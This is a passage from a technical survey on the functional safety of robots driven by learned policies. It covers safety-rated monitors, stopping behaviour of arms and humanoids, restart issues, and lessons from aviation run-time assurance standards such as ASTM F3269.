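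Robot makers therefore provide separate inputs for this choice. ABB activates its limits through safe input signals or keeps them permanently active, and KUKA also switches monitoring functions through inputs. A safety-rated logic controller can choose the limits based on a door switch or scanner. The task program may request the wide limits, but the logic controller applies them only when the sensors show that the area is empty. Hauke and colleagues recommend checking safety software for places where a signal with a lower performance level overrides one with a higher level. Switching to the wide limits on the task program's request alone would be such a case.

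Whether a zone stays active can also depend on the wiring. Doosan Robotics' *Safety Signal I/O* describes two forms of the signal that switches a zone on and off, one that activates the zone at high voltage and one that activates it at low voltage. A cut wire normally reads as low, so it turns the zone off in the first form and on in the second.

An integrator can also let the program tighten the speed and zone limits, but never loosen them beyond a fixed outer set. A software error can then stop the robot unnecessarily, but the outer limits still apply.

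### A neural network that locates people

If speed and separation monitoring relies on a neural network to find people in camera images, the monitor enforces the wrong speed limit when the network misses someone. The problem is worse if the learned policy uses the same cameras or was trained on similar images, because the monitor and the policy can then fail for the same reason. For example, both may miss a worker crouching behind a pallet, so the arm moves towards the worker at full speed.

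A second copy of the network doesn't help with this fault, because two identical networks make the same mistake on the same image. For such errors β is close to 100 per cent. A safety-rated laser scanner restores independence because it detects people by a different physical principle. The network can still request a lower speed, as long as it cannot override the scanner.

That rule removes much of the reason for using a network. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, object that conventional sensors cause spurious stops because they cannot distinguish a normal workflow from a hazardous action. But a network can prevent those stops only if it is allowed to keep the robot moving when the scanner would stop it, and safety then depends on the network.

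Huang and colleagues built a two-channel person detector from two inexpensive, unrated computer boards. Each board has its own memory, storage and power domain, and an independent timer checks that it is still running. The boards analyse the images separately, exchange regular status messages and measure each other's voltages, and either can command a stop.

In 10,000 processing cycles across three scenes, the average time from image to decision was 35 to 40 ms, and the longest was 58 ms. If a calculation overruns its time limit, the board commands a stop, so slow software costs production time but does not delay protection indefinitely. The team also introduced faults deliberately:

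| Fault | Time to detection | Time to recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Neural processor hangs | 2 ms | 0.3 s |
| Supply voltage drops | 38 ms | 40 s |
| Status messages stop | 52 ms | 40 s |
| Sensor fails | 2.0 s | 1.2 s |

The healthy board continues to protect people while the other restarts, but for up to 40 seconds the system has only one channel. The system deliberately detects sensor faults slowly, to filter out brief disturbances. If one event blinded both boards, a person walking at 1.6 m/s could cover 3.2 m before either detected the fault.

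These tests show that ordinary hardware can provide separate processing and detect several faults quickly, but not how often the network misses a person, which is the failure that duplication cannot fix. Huang and colleagues describe the work as a path towards Category 3 and PL d and do not claim full certification.

The distance rule is another shared cause of failure, because both boards would apply the same inadequate margin even if they were perfectly separate. A large language model helped derive the rule from the text of the safety standard during design. The rule allows for relative movement during the processing delay and then adds 1.5 times the robot's braking distance. A robot that brakes from 1 m/s at 2.5 m/s² travels 0.2 m, so the extra half adds 0.1 m. A person walking towards the robot covers 0.64 m in the 0.4 seconds it takes to stop, so this margin is too small.

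### One computer for the monitor and the policy

Running the monitor on the same computer as the policy saves hardware, but the monitor no longer has a separate processor or protected timing. A policy that fills the memory or occupies every processor core can delay the limit check while the arm is speeding up. A drop in voltage may also leave both programs running but producing wrong results. This is more dangerous than a complete loss of power, which is usually harmless because the brakes stop the arm.

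Two processors in one cabinet can share weaknesses. exida's *The importance of considering common cause with redundant systems* points out that redundant controllers often share a chassis and a backplane, the board that connects them, and that designers do not always count this as a common cause of failure.

The clearest way to make the monitor independent is to run it on a safety controller with its own processors, memory and protected power supply, while the policy runs on another computer and sends only target positions. If the two must share hardware, the system has to reserve memory and processor time for the monitor, and a separate timer has to cut motor power when a limit check is late. The certification then has to cover everything that enforces this separation, including the relevant parts of the operating system.

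Without such a partition, the policy becomes part of the safety case. Hauke and colleagues give a comparable rule for software that combines several safety functions. Developers can rarely separate the functions in practice, so all of the software must meet the strictest performance level that applies to any of them. Likewise, a neural network on an unpartitioned computer would have to meet PL d, even though the monitor was meant to make that unnecessary.

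### Retraining without recertifying the monitor

Developers may retrain a policy every week, but safety software takes longer to change. Hauke and colleagues call for new module tests, integration tests and validation after a code change. If the specification changes, it also has to be verified again.

If the monitor is independent of the motion software, it can be certified without certifying the policy. Its certificate depends on its hardware, its software and the signals it receives. If the bound P(*F* | *S*) ≤ *p* holds for every possible behaviour of the motion software, it also holds for any later version of the policy, so the manufacturer has no reason to certify the monitor again when the policy changes. Testing many versions of the policy cannot provide the same assurance, because the next version may behave differently.

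The integrator's validation of the cell is a separate matter. It depends on assumptions about the task, and retraining can invalidate them without affecting the monitor's certificate. Several changes call for a new check:

- The policy picks up heavier or differently shaped parts than the monitor's settings allow for.
- The policy uses a new tool. Hyundai Robotics' *Matters to be checked upon replacing safety devices* lists the tool data and the monitor's model of the tool among the items to check.
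- The policy moves in ways that the stopping tests did not cover, in a cell where the integrator set the margins from measured paths instead of the worst case.
- The policy brings the tool near a table edge or another place where it could trap a hand, and the risk assessment did not include that contact.
- The policy starts pressing on parts or surfaces. ABB warns that outside forces can impair its supervision because they change how closely the motors follow their targets. Its monitor has a function that tolerates contact, but nobody may enter the robot's working space while that function is active.

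A change in how often the policy reaches a limit matters mainly for single-channel Category 2 systems, which should normally test themselves at least 100 times as often as the safety function has to act.

Retraining the policy affects the monitor's certification if the policy and the person detector share part of a neural network. Developers sometimes use one image-processing network for both tasks to save computing power. Retraining the policy then also changes how the detector locates people, even if nobody intended that. To retrain the policy without affecting the certification, developers have to freeze the shared part or give the detector its own network.

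## Does stopping always make the robot safe?

An independent monitor can stop a robot in time if there is enough room to stop. Stopping protects people only if the robot harms nobody as it slows down, stands still and starts again.

A fixed arm usually meets the first two of these conditions. Its base is bolted down, so it cannot fall over. Springs press the brakes closed and electric power holds them open, so a power cut locks the joints and the arm stays put without electricity or software. Ding, Cui and colleagues, engineers at Siemens, call this property "fail-passive" in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026). For machinery in general, the European Union's Machinery Regulation similarly requires that a stopped part not drift from its position unless the drift presents no risk.

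### When a stopped arm can still do harm

When an arm has trapped a person, its brakes can keep it pressed against them. Suppose an arm presses a hand against a table, and the hand and arm together give way by 1 mm for every 50 N. If the arm travels another 3 mm before it stops, the force rises by 150 N and stays at that level until someone frees the hand. After a category 2 stop, the controller can reverse the arm by a few centimetres, but after a category 0 stop the motors cannot move it. The cell therefore also needs a way to move the arm without motor power. Workers have to practise using it, because releasing the brake of a joint that carries the arm's weight can lower the arm onto the person. The Machinery Regulation requires the instructions for use to describe what to do after an accident.

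The brakes stop the joints but don't secure whatever the gripper holds. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, warn that removing power may release a load, as happens when an electromagnet switches off. Springs that hold the gripper closed prevent this, and so does keeping the gripper powered when the motors' power is cut. The Machinery Regulation prohibits lifting machinery from letting loads fall freely when the power fails, but it acknowledges that some magnetic and vacuum pads do not fully meet its requirements against dropping loads.

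A load can also slip or swing when the arm brakes hard. If an arm moving downwards brakes at 5 m/s², the gripper must support about one and a half times the part's weight. A part hanging on a 0.5 m sling swings about 0.22 m past the gripper if the arm stops abruptly from 1 m/s. A gentle category 1 stop reduces both effects but needs more stopping distance.

If an arm stops while holding a running heat gun, the gun heats a single spot and may start a fire. The signal that stops the arm therefore has to switch off the tool too. After being switched off, a grinding disc takes time to run down and a soldering iron stays hot for minutes. If people could reach such a tool while it can still injure them, the Machinery Regulation calls for a guard that stays locked until that risk has ended. The arm also has to withdraw some tools from the workpiece, which requires motor power and therefore a category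 1 or 2 stop. For a taught program, the integrator can store a withdrawal movement for each part of the program. Under a learned policy, the arm may stop anywhere, so the controller would have to retrace the last few centimetres of its recorded movement.

If two arms carry one object and only one of them stops, they may bend the object or drop it. This can also happen if both make a category 0 stop at the same time, because their brakes may differ. From 1 m/s, an arm that brakes at 5 m/s² travels 100 mm and one that brakes at 4 m/s² travels 125 mm, and a rigid object cannot absorb the 25 mm difference. The arms need a shared stop signal and a coordinated category 1 stop, in which the motors slow both arms along matching paths. The grippers should still have some give, because a controller such as ABB's switches to category 0 if a category 1 stop takes too long.

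An arm on a wheeled base can tip over if the base brakes too hard. A robot whose centre of mass is 1 m above the floor and 0.3 m behind the front wheels tips forward if it brakes harder than 0.3 × 9.81, or about 2.9 m/s². If the arm reaches forward with a load and the centre of mass moves to 0.15 m behind the wheels, the limit falls to about 1.5 m/s². The braking distance from a speed of 1.5 m/s then doubles, from 0.38 m to 0.76 m. The integrator can use a category 1 stop that brakes gently enough for the worst arm position, or a safety-rated limit that keeps the arm folded while the base moves.

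All these measures still end in a standstill that lasts without further control. A robot that has to balance cannot rely on that.

### A humanoid that falls without power

A walking humanoid falls if it loses power, and may also fall if its joints freeze mid-step. To stop safely, it has to finish the step, stand upright and keep balancing, all of which depend on its control software.

Ding and colleagues built a work cell to find out how much of such a stop existing methods can certify. In the cell, a Unitree G1 humanoid carries a one-inch cube between two stations along a conveyor. The cell measures about 3 m by 1.5 m. The conveyor encloses most of it, and a light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone passing through, guards the one open side.

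The safety function has three stages:

- **Detection:** the light curtain or an emergency stop button sends a signal to a safety-rated input module.
- **Evaluation:** a safety-rated industrial controller, or safety PLC, decides that the robot must stop.
- **Reaction:** the PLC sends the command over a wireless safety protocol to a program on the robot's own computer, which tells the walking controller to halt and stand. If the messages cease, a timeout triggers the same halt.

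The equipment for detection and evaluation is certified and has known failure rates. Ding and colleagues compare the humanoid with a published Siemens design for an emergency stop on an ordinary machine. The reaction stage of that design consists of two monitored switches that cut the motor power, with about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, and the whole design reaches PL e. The humanoid has no such switches, because cutting its power would make it fall. It relies instead on a computer without a safety rating and the manufacturer's walking controller, and nobody has established a failure rate for either.

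The reaction stage also takes most of the time:

| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain detects a person | 11 ms | Data sheet |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms | Configured |
| Safety PLC runs its program | 15–40 ms | Measured |
| Wireless message reaches the robot | 30–39 ms; timeout 192 ms | Measured; configured |
| Robot's computer processes the message | 5–20 ms | Measured |
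| Robot comes to a balanced standstill | 0.3–1.0 s | Measured |

Ding and colleagues give a worst case of about 1.1 s, which includes 39 ms for the wireless message. If the message takes the full 192 ms the timeout allows, the total is almost 1.3 s. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 2 m in that time, which is more than the cell's shorter side. The curtain would have to be at least 2 m from the robot, and farther if the robot could be walking towards it. Ding and colleagues restrict the robot's route and speed for this reason.

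How long the robot takes to stop depends partly on where it is in its gait. It can slow down quickly with both feet on the ground, but if one foot is in the air, it has to place that foot first. Braking abruptly is not always safer, because it can push the robot beyond what its balance controller can correct.

The team tested the loss of communication in four ways, such as switching off the wireless access point, three times each. In all 12 trials the robot reached a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 s. This shows that the timeout works, but 12 stops without a fall are weak evidence of reliability. If every stop carries the same risk of a fall, the trials show with 95 per cent confidence only that the risk is below 22 per cent. Ding and colleagues leave reliability, stopping distances at different speeds and the rate of needless stops to a later study.

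They do not claim PL e for the complete system or any failure rate for the robot's reaction. They describe their separation distance as an estimate from worst-case measurements, not a certified value, and they exclude the robot's own laser-based obstacle stop from the safety argument. They tentatively compare the halt to a category 1 stop, but category 2 seems closer because the motors keep their power at standstill. IEC 60204-1 normally requires category 0 or 1 for an emergency stop. According to Gao and colleagues, it makes an exception where keeping the power on prevents additional hazards and a monitor supervises the standstill.

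A certified monitor outside the robot therefore cannot make this humanoid's motion acceptable by itself. The monitor can issue the command fully independently, but the motion software has to carry it out. A fault in the walking controller could send the robot towards a person and also prevent it from stopping. Even after a successful stop, the robot can fall if the controller crashes. Until someone can certify the reaction, Ding and colleagues recommend slower walking and physical protection against falls. A barrier or an exclusion zone would have to allow for the robot's full height and reach.

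Existing standards offer little help because most assume fixed or statically stable robots, as the engineering association IEEE (2025) points out. BSI, the British standards body, notes that ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, does not address the risks of mobility, and that the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance actively. ISO's working draft for industrial mobile robots also excludes them. ISO 25785-1 will cover robots that could become unstable without power, but it is still a committee draft.

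### Predicting whether a humanoid can stop

A stop command can arrive at any moment, including one when the robot cannot stop safely. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to recognise such moments on the same model of humanoid. In their set-up, a separate stopping controller brings the robot to an upright stance with its arms in a default position. The network estimates

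*V*(*x*) = P(the robot reaches this stance within the time limit, without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint-limit violation | the stop begins in state *x*)

To produce training data, the team recorded the robot's states as it picked up an object, carried it and put it down. They loaded each state into a simulator, triggered the stop and noted the outcome. In later rounds, they concentrated on states whose outcomes the network had predicted wrongly.

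About 28 per cent of simulated stops failed when the team sampled moments evenly across the task, and 35 per cent failed when the stops began from states recorded on the real robot. In most failures, the robot stayed upright with its legs still, but its upper body hit something while moving to the default position, because the stopping controller had no information about the surroundings. The risk was highest while the robot was picking up or putting down the object.

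The network's errors depend on how cautiously the team sets its decision threshold:

| Setting in simulation | Stoppable states identified | Unstoppable states identified |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 62% | 99.4% |
| Balanced | 94% | 94% |
| Permissive | 99% | 82% |

On five new runs of the real robot, the network identified 94 per cent of the unstoppable states and 70 per cent of the stoppable ones. The share of unstoppable states it identified fell from 89 to 75 per cent in simulations with higher friction, where an abrupt stop can make the robot trip over its own feet.

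SIL 2, a safety grade comparable to PL d, requires a function in continuous use to have fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Accuracy above 99 per cent does not establish this, although Sun and colleagues argue that it satisfies SIL 2. If a robot entered one unstoppable state a minute and the network independently missed 0.6 per cent of them, it would miss about one every three hours. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the network, write that such a monitor can reduce the risk but does not by itself provide a certifiable failure rate.

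The network can also trigger a stop early, before the robot enters an unstoppable state. But if the robot can't pick up the object without entering such a state, stopping early every time prevents it from doing its job. A stopping controller that moves the arms clear of the conveyor would address the cause. Sun and colleagues propose using the failures they found to improve their stopping controller.

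### Restarting after a stop

People often approach a stopped robot to clear a jam or collect a part, so an unexpected restart can injure them. The Machinery Regulation requires protective devices to prevent moving parts from starting while an operator can reach them. An interlocked guard must also prevent a start until it is closed.

Whether a robot may restart automatically depends on the type of stop. After an emergency stop, the machine must not restart by itself. Ding and colleagues apply the same rule to their light curtain: an operator has to clear the open side and acknowledge the stop on a control panel before the robot can move. A curtain detects people only as they cross it, so someone may still be inside the cell when the beams are clear. Gao and colleagues note that when a robot stops because a person has entered a shared space, ISO/TS 15066 permits it to resume automatically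 under defined conditions. Automatic restart suits a scanner that covers the whole area within the robot's reach.

These rules cover when a robot may restart, but if it runs a learned policy, its next movement is also a concern. A taught program can continue from a known point on its path, whereas a learned policy computes its next movement from images of a scene that may have changed. The policy may also have kept running while the robot was stopped.

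*DeRail* (2026), a study of changing instructions mid-task, tested whether a policy can learn to wait. The researchers trained it on 100 examples in which the instruction was "remain still" and the arm did not move. In simulation, they then gave it this instruction partway through ten other tasks. Over the next 100 control steps, about five seconds, the gripper travelled 41 cm on average and ended 23 cm from where it was when the instruction came. When the gripper was already near an object, the policy tended to continue the grasp. An instruction to wait therefore cannot replace a protective stop, and during a category 2 stop the controller must keep the policy's commands from reaching the motors.

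Commands the policy issued before a stop can also cause problems when the robot restarts. Gao and colleagues describe a policy that plans 50 movements at a time and normally replaces the plan within 0.8 s. After a ten-second stop, the rest of the plan is more than ten seconds old. Someone may have moved the part during the stop, and *ForkCast* (2026) notes that a displaced object can invalidate a sequence in progress. If the software kept stepping through its plan while the arm stood still, the next target could also be far from the arm's position, and the arm would lurch towards it. Gao and colleagues recommend giving each sequence an expiry time and checking fresh observations before reusing any plan. The recovery system in *VLA-Corrector* (2026) similarly discards pending movements before it takes over.

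Clearing the queue does not help a policy whose memory has recorded the pause. Zhang and An (2026), in *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, tested policies that store images from earlier in the task so that they can count repetitions. In one simulated task, the robot had to move a cube a set number of times and then press a button. Two five-second pauses cut successful runs from 47 to 16 out of 50, and in a similar task from 44 to 10. In nearly all the failures, the robot stopped repeating the movement too early. The training demonstrations ran at a steady pace, so the policy learned to treat elapsed time as progress.

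Training with added pauses did not solve the problem, but when Zhang and An kept images from the pause out of the memory, the number of successful runs returned to within three of the original. This remedy suits protective stops because the controller knows exactly when each one begins and ends. The pauses did not affect a policy without memory, but it completed only 18 of the 50 runs even without them.

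An operator may also want the robot to do something else after a stop, such as putting down a part. *DeRail* describes simulated tests of such changes, in which the remaining movements were discarded and any stored context was cleared. The widely used policy π0.5 completed the new task in 90 per cent of runs when the change came after 10 steps, but in only 34 per cent when it came after 25. By then the gripper was often close to the first object, and the policy continued with the old task or drifted towards it. A correction that steers the policy away from competing tasks raised the success rate after 25 steps to 44 per cent.

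Stopping can itself create an unfamiliar scene. Ding and colleagues warn that an interruption during handling may leave the workpiece in an unknown state, for instance half inserted or loose in the gripper. Restarting the task is more predictable than resuming it midway. The operator removes the workpiece, a checked program slowly returns the arm to its starting position, and the policy begins again with new images and an empty memory. Each stop then leaves an unfinished part and takes some of the operator's time.

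## How has aviation bounded controllers it cannot certify?

An aircraft in flight, like a walking humanoid, cannot be made safe by switching it off. If its controller fails, something else has to keep flying it. Since the 1990s, aviation engineers have been developing run-time assurance, a method that lets uncertified software control an aircraft while certified parts watch it and can take over. The safety-rated monitor on a robot arm is a simple case of this method. The aviation rules specify what the certified parts have to cover.

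### From Simplex to ASTM F3269

Aviation authorities normally rely on design-time assurance. Before an aircraft flies, its developer works out what would happen if each component failed, and documents how the component's requirements, design, code and tests correspond. Authorities expect more evidence for components whose failure would be more dangerous. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) explains that this is difficult for a neural network because training sets its weights, which can number in the thousands, and nobody can trace a weight back to a requirement.

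Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the alternative to certifying a controller back to the Simplex architecture, which Seto, Krogh and colleagues proposed in 1998 for upgrading control systems while they run. A Simplex system uses a controller that performs well but is too complex to verify, and switches to a less capable one that is simple enough to verify when the first is about to make the system unsafe. In 2001 Sha described this idea as "using simplicity to control complexity" and applied it to aerospace.

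In 2013, Clark and colleagues at the US Air Force Research Laboratory applied the term "run time assurance" to this arrangement and studied how to calculate the boundary at which the system should switch controllers. In 2015, Schierman and colleagues extended the arrangement to systems with several fallbacks, at levels from the innermost control loop to fleet mission planning.

ASTM, a standards organisation, turned the method into a standard for drones in 2017. The first edition, F3269-17, was titled *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft*. The current edition, F3269-21, is titled *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It is still written mainly for drones, but ASTM notes that it may also suit aspects of crewed aircraft and ground systems.

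### The five parts

Suppose a neural network flies a small drone that must stay inside a geofence, a boundary drawn on a map. Under F3269, the system has five parts:

1. The complex function, here the neural network, computes steering commands. F3269 uses this name for any function without accepted aviation assurance, so an off-the-shelf car part can count as one too.
2. The input manager gathers data on the drone's position and speed. Some of the data may come from unassured sensors, so the input manager compares independent measurements using a model of how the drone can move. It passes on only data that it has validated.
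3. The safety monitor looks for misbehaviour. It can watch the drone's movement, the network's output, or both.
4. The switch sends one set of commands to the drone, from whichever source the monitor selects.
5. The recovery function, for example a simple autopilot that turns the drone around, supplies the commands after the monitor intervenes.

Every part except the neural network must be assured. The standard also distinguishes two boundaries. The drone must never cross the predefined bound, here the geofence, and ASTM counts any crossing as a failure of the whole run-time assurance system. The trigger threshold lies far enough inside that bound to leave the recovery function room to act.

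If a drone flies straight at a geofence at 20 m/s, and sensing, deciding and banking take 0.5 s altogether, it travels 10 m before it starts to turn. In a 45-degree bank, its turning radius is *v*²/*g*, or 41 m. The threshold that triggers the turn therefore has to lie at least 51 m inside the geofence.

The same reasoning applies to any recovery function. Let *R* be the set of states from which the recovery function can keep the system safe, and let δ be the total delay before it takes effect. The monitor may leave the complex function in control at time *t* only if

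*x*(*t* + δ) ∈ *R*

for every state *x* that the complex function could bring about during the delay. For a robot arm, the condition means that the stopping distance must fit within the space left before the protected area. On an ABB robot, the configured limit corresponds to the trigger threshold and the edge of the protected area to the predefined bound.

The designer also has to decide when the complex function gets control back. If this happens as soon as the drone is inside the threshold again, the network may steer it straight back toward the geofence, and control can switch back and forth rapidly, which engineers call chattering. A robot that waits for an operator to reset it after a stop avoids the problem, but resetting it takes the operator's time.

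### Coverage and assurance levels

F3269 limits the complex function to conditions in which the other parts can protect the aircraft. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the designer first maps the function's intended range of operation, using dimensions such as speed, control authority or sensor range. At every point on this map there must be a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If several monitors cover the regions *M*₁, *M*₂ and so on, and several recovery functions cover *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on, then

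coverage = (*M*₁ ∪ *M*₂ ∪ …) ∩ (*R*₁ ∪ *R*₂ ∪ …)

Each monitor must also be able to trigger a recovery function that works at the point in question. If there is a gap, the designer has to add a monitor or a recovery function, or prohibit operation there.

This rule would severely restrict the humanoid in Sun and colleagues' simulations, because the robot has no working recovery function for the states from which its stops failed. If it has to pass through such states to pick up an object, it would not be allowed to pick up objects until someone improves the stop.

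Coverage is much better for a fixed arm, because its monitor can check every position and speed and its brakes work in every pose. But the designer chooses the dimensions of the coverage map. If the map includes only position and speed, coverage can be complete even though no monitor checks whether the tool is sharp or the workpiece is hot.

Aviation assigns each function a design assurance level, from A, where failure could be catastrophic, to E, where failure has no effect on safety. Nagarajan and colleagues give a second rule, that the parts bounding a complex function need the level the function itself would have needed without them. If a fault in the neural network could be catastrophic, the input manager, monitor, switch and recovery function all need level A. Run-time assurance therefore requires the same rigour as before, but applies it to parts simple enough to meet it.

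The equivalent for a robot is to require the same performance level from the sensors, the monitor and the mechanism that stops the arm. Ding and colleagues' humanoid cell does not meet this requirement, because its certified light curtain and controller depend on an unrated walking controller to stop the robot.

### Where a robot arm differs from an aircraft

Each part in F3269 has a counterpart on a robot arm, but the match is imperfect:

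| Part in F3269 | Counterpart on a robot arm | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Planner or learned policy | Has to touch objects to do its work |
| Input manager | Checks on encoders, messages and payload | Outside forces on the arm can upset some of these checks |
| Safety monitor | Safety-rated monitor | Checks how the arm moves, not what it touches |
| Switch | Circuit that cuts motor power, or logic that blocks the policy's commands | Can cut off every source of commands at once |
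| Recovery function | Brakes or a controlled stop | Usually ends in a standstill that needs no further control |

The last difference favours the robot. An aircraft's recovery function needs sensors, power and control surfaces, and must keep working until the aircraft lands or the original controller resumes. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), a set of NASA recommendations, calls for proof that the recovery function is safe from any state in which the monitor might invoke it. Those states include steep dives and unusual attitudes for an aircraft, whereas a fixed arm's states vary mainly in pose, speed and load.

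When an aircraft has several monitors, one might command a climb to clear a hill while another commands a descent to avoid traffic, so the designer has to rank them in advance. Robot arms seldom have this conflict because almost every monitor commands a stop. An exception is an arm that has trapped someone, where backing away may be safer than standing still.

A safe limit is easier to set for an aircraft than for a robot arm. An aircraft in flight should never touch anything solid, so its monitor can use the boundary of free space as the limit. A robot arm has to touch things to do its work. Suppose a learned policy pushes a connector into its socket with a force of 100 N, and the integrator sets the force limit at 120 N to allow this. The same limit also allows the arm to press on someone's hand with 100 N. A limit below 100 N would protect the hand better but would prevent the robot from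 inserting the connector. Distinguishing the two cases would require a certified way to detect what the arm is touching, which F3269 does not provide.

An aircraft can also carry a map of the ground because the ground doesn't move, but the monitor in a robot cell needs reliable sensors to locate people as they move.

### Bounded controllers in flight

The best-known example of run-time assurance is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, which stops military jets from flying into the ground when the pilot has blacked out or lost track of the terrain. Brat and Pai describe how it warns the pilot of an imminent impact and takes control if the pilot does not respond. The US Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in 2014, and it has since saved more than ten aircraft.

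Auto-GCAS's developers ranked its requirements in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Military pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose, and they would switch off a system that kept interfering. Auto-GCAS therefore continuously predicts the path of an escape manoeuvre, in which the jet rolls upright and pulls up hard, and compares it with a stored terrain map. It intervenes only when the escape path is about to meet the ground, by which time an attentive pilot would normally have acted.

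A rough calculation shows the benefit of prediction for a jet diving at 30 degrees and 250 m/s. If the jet needs one second to respond and then pulls up with a net acceleration of 40 m/s², it loses 125 m of height in the first second and about 210 m during the pull-up, so recovery has to be triggered at least 335 m above flat ground. A fixed minimum height of 335 m would protect this jet, but would also trigger recovery whenever a pilot flew level at 100 m. A system that predicts the flight path can allow the level flight and still trigger recovery from the dive in time. FANUC's optional stop prediction applies the same principle to a robot arm.

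This record is good evidence that an automatic monitor and recovery function can save lives without interfering unnecessarily. It is weaker evidence about learned controllers, because Auto-GCAS usually bounds a trained pilot, who very rarely heads for the ground.

The X-62A, a modified F-16 at the US Air Force Test Pilot School, comes closer to a robot running a learned policy. In late 2022, the Air Force and the defence research agency DARPA installed machine-learning agents that could fly it. According to The Air Current, a system of "safety trips", first proven in the late 1990s, checks more than 200 limits. If the aircraft approaches one, the system disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot on board. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, described the experience as "disconcerting" because the situation seems to keep getting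 worse before it slowly improves.

In 2023 the agents flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were 1.1 seconds apart. The safety pilots never had to disengage the agents during the dogfights. Kohler does not say how many automatic trips occurred, so it is unclear how often the agents approached a limit.

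The project also shows how much an independent monitor can simplify changes to the software it bounds. The teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights but did not change the safety trips. Gray told The Air Current that every test had counted as low risk, meaning no riskier than normal flying in an F-16. Twenty-one flights are too few to establish this, because even with no accidents they would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the risk is below 13 per cent per flight. The low-risk rating depends mainly on the trips' record over more than two decades and on the pilot.

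A robot cell has an equivalent of the X-62A's trips but not of its safety pilot. A stopped arm can wait for help, but the X-62A needs someone ready to fly it. ASTM allows a person to act as the recovery function, and two of the examples prepared for F3269-21 rely on this. In one, a machine-learning autopilot that adapts during flight has both an automatic recovery function and a pilot who can disengage the autopilot. In the other, a neural network corrects for differences between a drone's actual behaviour and its designers' model. Nagarajan and colleagues report that an experimental aircraft has flown with this type of system for two decades.

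On drones without a pilot, the monitor must work without human backup. NASA has flown small drones with Safeguard, a geofencing unit that works independently of the autopilot and can end the flight before the drone crosses a boundary. In NASA's Traveler project, Skoog, Hook and Ryan used F3269-17 as a basis for a drone with several monitors, and proposed ranking conflicting interventions by risk.

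The German Aerospace Center's design for a cargo drone, ALAADy, also ends the flight if the aircraft violates its geofence. This is aviation's nearest equivalent to a robot's protective stop. Ending the flight is acceptable because the drone flies over unpopulated areas, where the aircraft may be lost but is unlikely to hit anyone. Similarly, a bad stop inside a fenced robot cell with no one in it damages only equipment.

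### Assurance for the bounded function

Engineers disagree about whether the complex function still needs its own assurance once certified parts surround it. ASTM presents run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance. Run-time assurance appeals to developers because they can use functions that nobody could certify by conventional means and upgrade them later with few changes to the aircraft's approval.

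Brat and Pai argue that a function must still be assured even when run-time assurance monitors it. The aircraft has to be safe as a whole, and the function and the monitor may interact in unforeseen and hazardous ways. Evidence about the function is a second line of defence against such interactions. They also point out that, under F3269-21, designers should not use run-time assurance to make up for a poor complex function. Without assurance objectives for the function, they argue, designers have no basis for deciding whether it is poor.

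One objection is that this brings back the original problem, since developers who could assure a neural network by accepted methods would have much less need for a monitor. In a 2016 study of low-cost autopilots for small aeroplanes, Hook and colleagues suggested a compromise that would give developers partial credit for whatever assurance work they have done, without requiring a complete case.

A simple model shows what such evidence could be worth. Suppose a monitor can fail without anyone noticing, and a technician tests it once a year. A failure leads to harm only if the complex function then does something dangerous before the next test. If the function does so at random, μ times a year on average, the proportion of monitor failures that lead to harm is

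1 − (1 − e^(−μ))/μ

| Dangerous actions by the complex function | Monitor failures that lead to harm |
|---|---|
| One a day | 99.7% |
| One a year | 37% |
| One in 100 years | 0.5% |

If the function misbehaves every day, almost every monitor failure leads to harm, but the rate of harm cannot exceed the monitor's failure rate, however bad the function is. This supports ASTM's position, provided the monitor covers every hazard and nothing disables it when the function misbehaves. A function that misbehaves only once a century makes the system about 200 times safer, which supports Brat and Pai.

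That extra safety counts only if someone can demonstrate it. A tester would need 300 years of operation without a dangerous action to demonstrate it with 95 per cent confidence for a learned policy.

The dispute matters most for hazards that no monitor can detect, where the coverage rule fails and the quality of the complex function is the only protection. A robot arm that works by touching things may have many such hazards.

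Existing practice for industrial robots is closer to ASTM's position, although watching a taught program run provides some of the evidence Brat and Pai want. Generated motion lacks that evidence unless another kind of test provides it.

### What regulators have accepted

The FAA treats run-time assurance for learned systems as a subject for research. Its 2024 roadmap lists three questions that researchers have to answer:

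- Did the designers build the right model for judging whether the system is safe?
- If the backup can guarantee safe performance, why is it not the primary system?
- How confident can anyone be in that guarantee?

A robot arm needs its complex function because the backup only stops the arm, and a stopped arm does no work. If an aircraft's backup can complete the flight, the developer has to show that the complex function improves performance enough to justify the risk it adds.

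The FAA also differs from ASTM on upgrades. It distinguishes learned systems, which stay fixed in service, from learning systems, which continue to adapt. Each new version of a learned system must go through safety assurance. The FAA gives assurance for learning systems a lower priority and regards it as a matter for further research. In the meantime, it encourages companies to gain experience with less critical functions and with lower-risk aircraft such as small drones.

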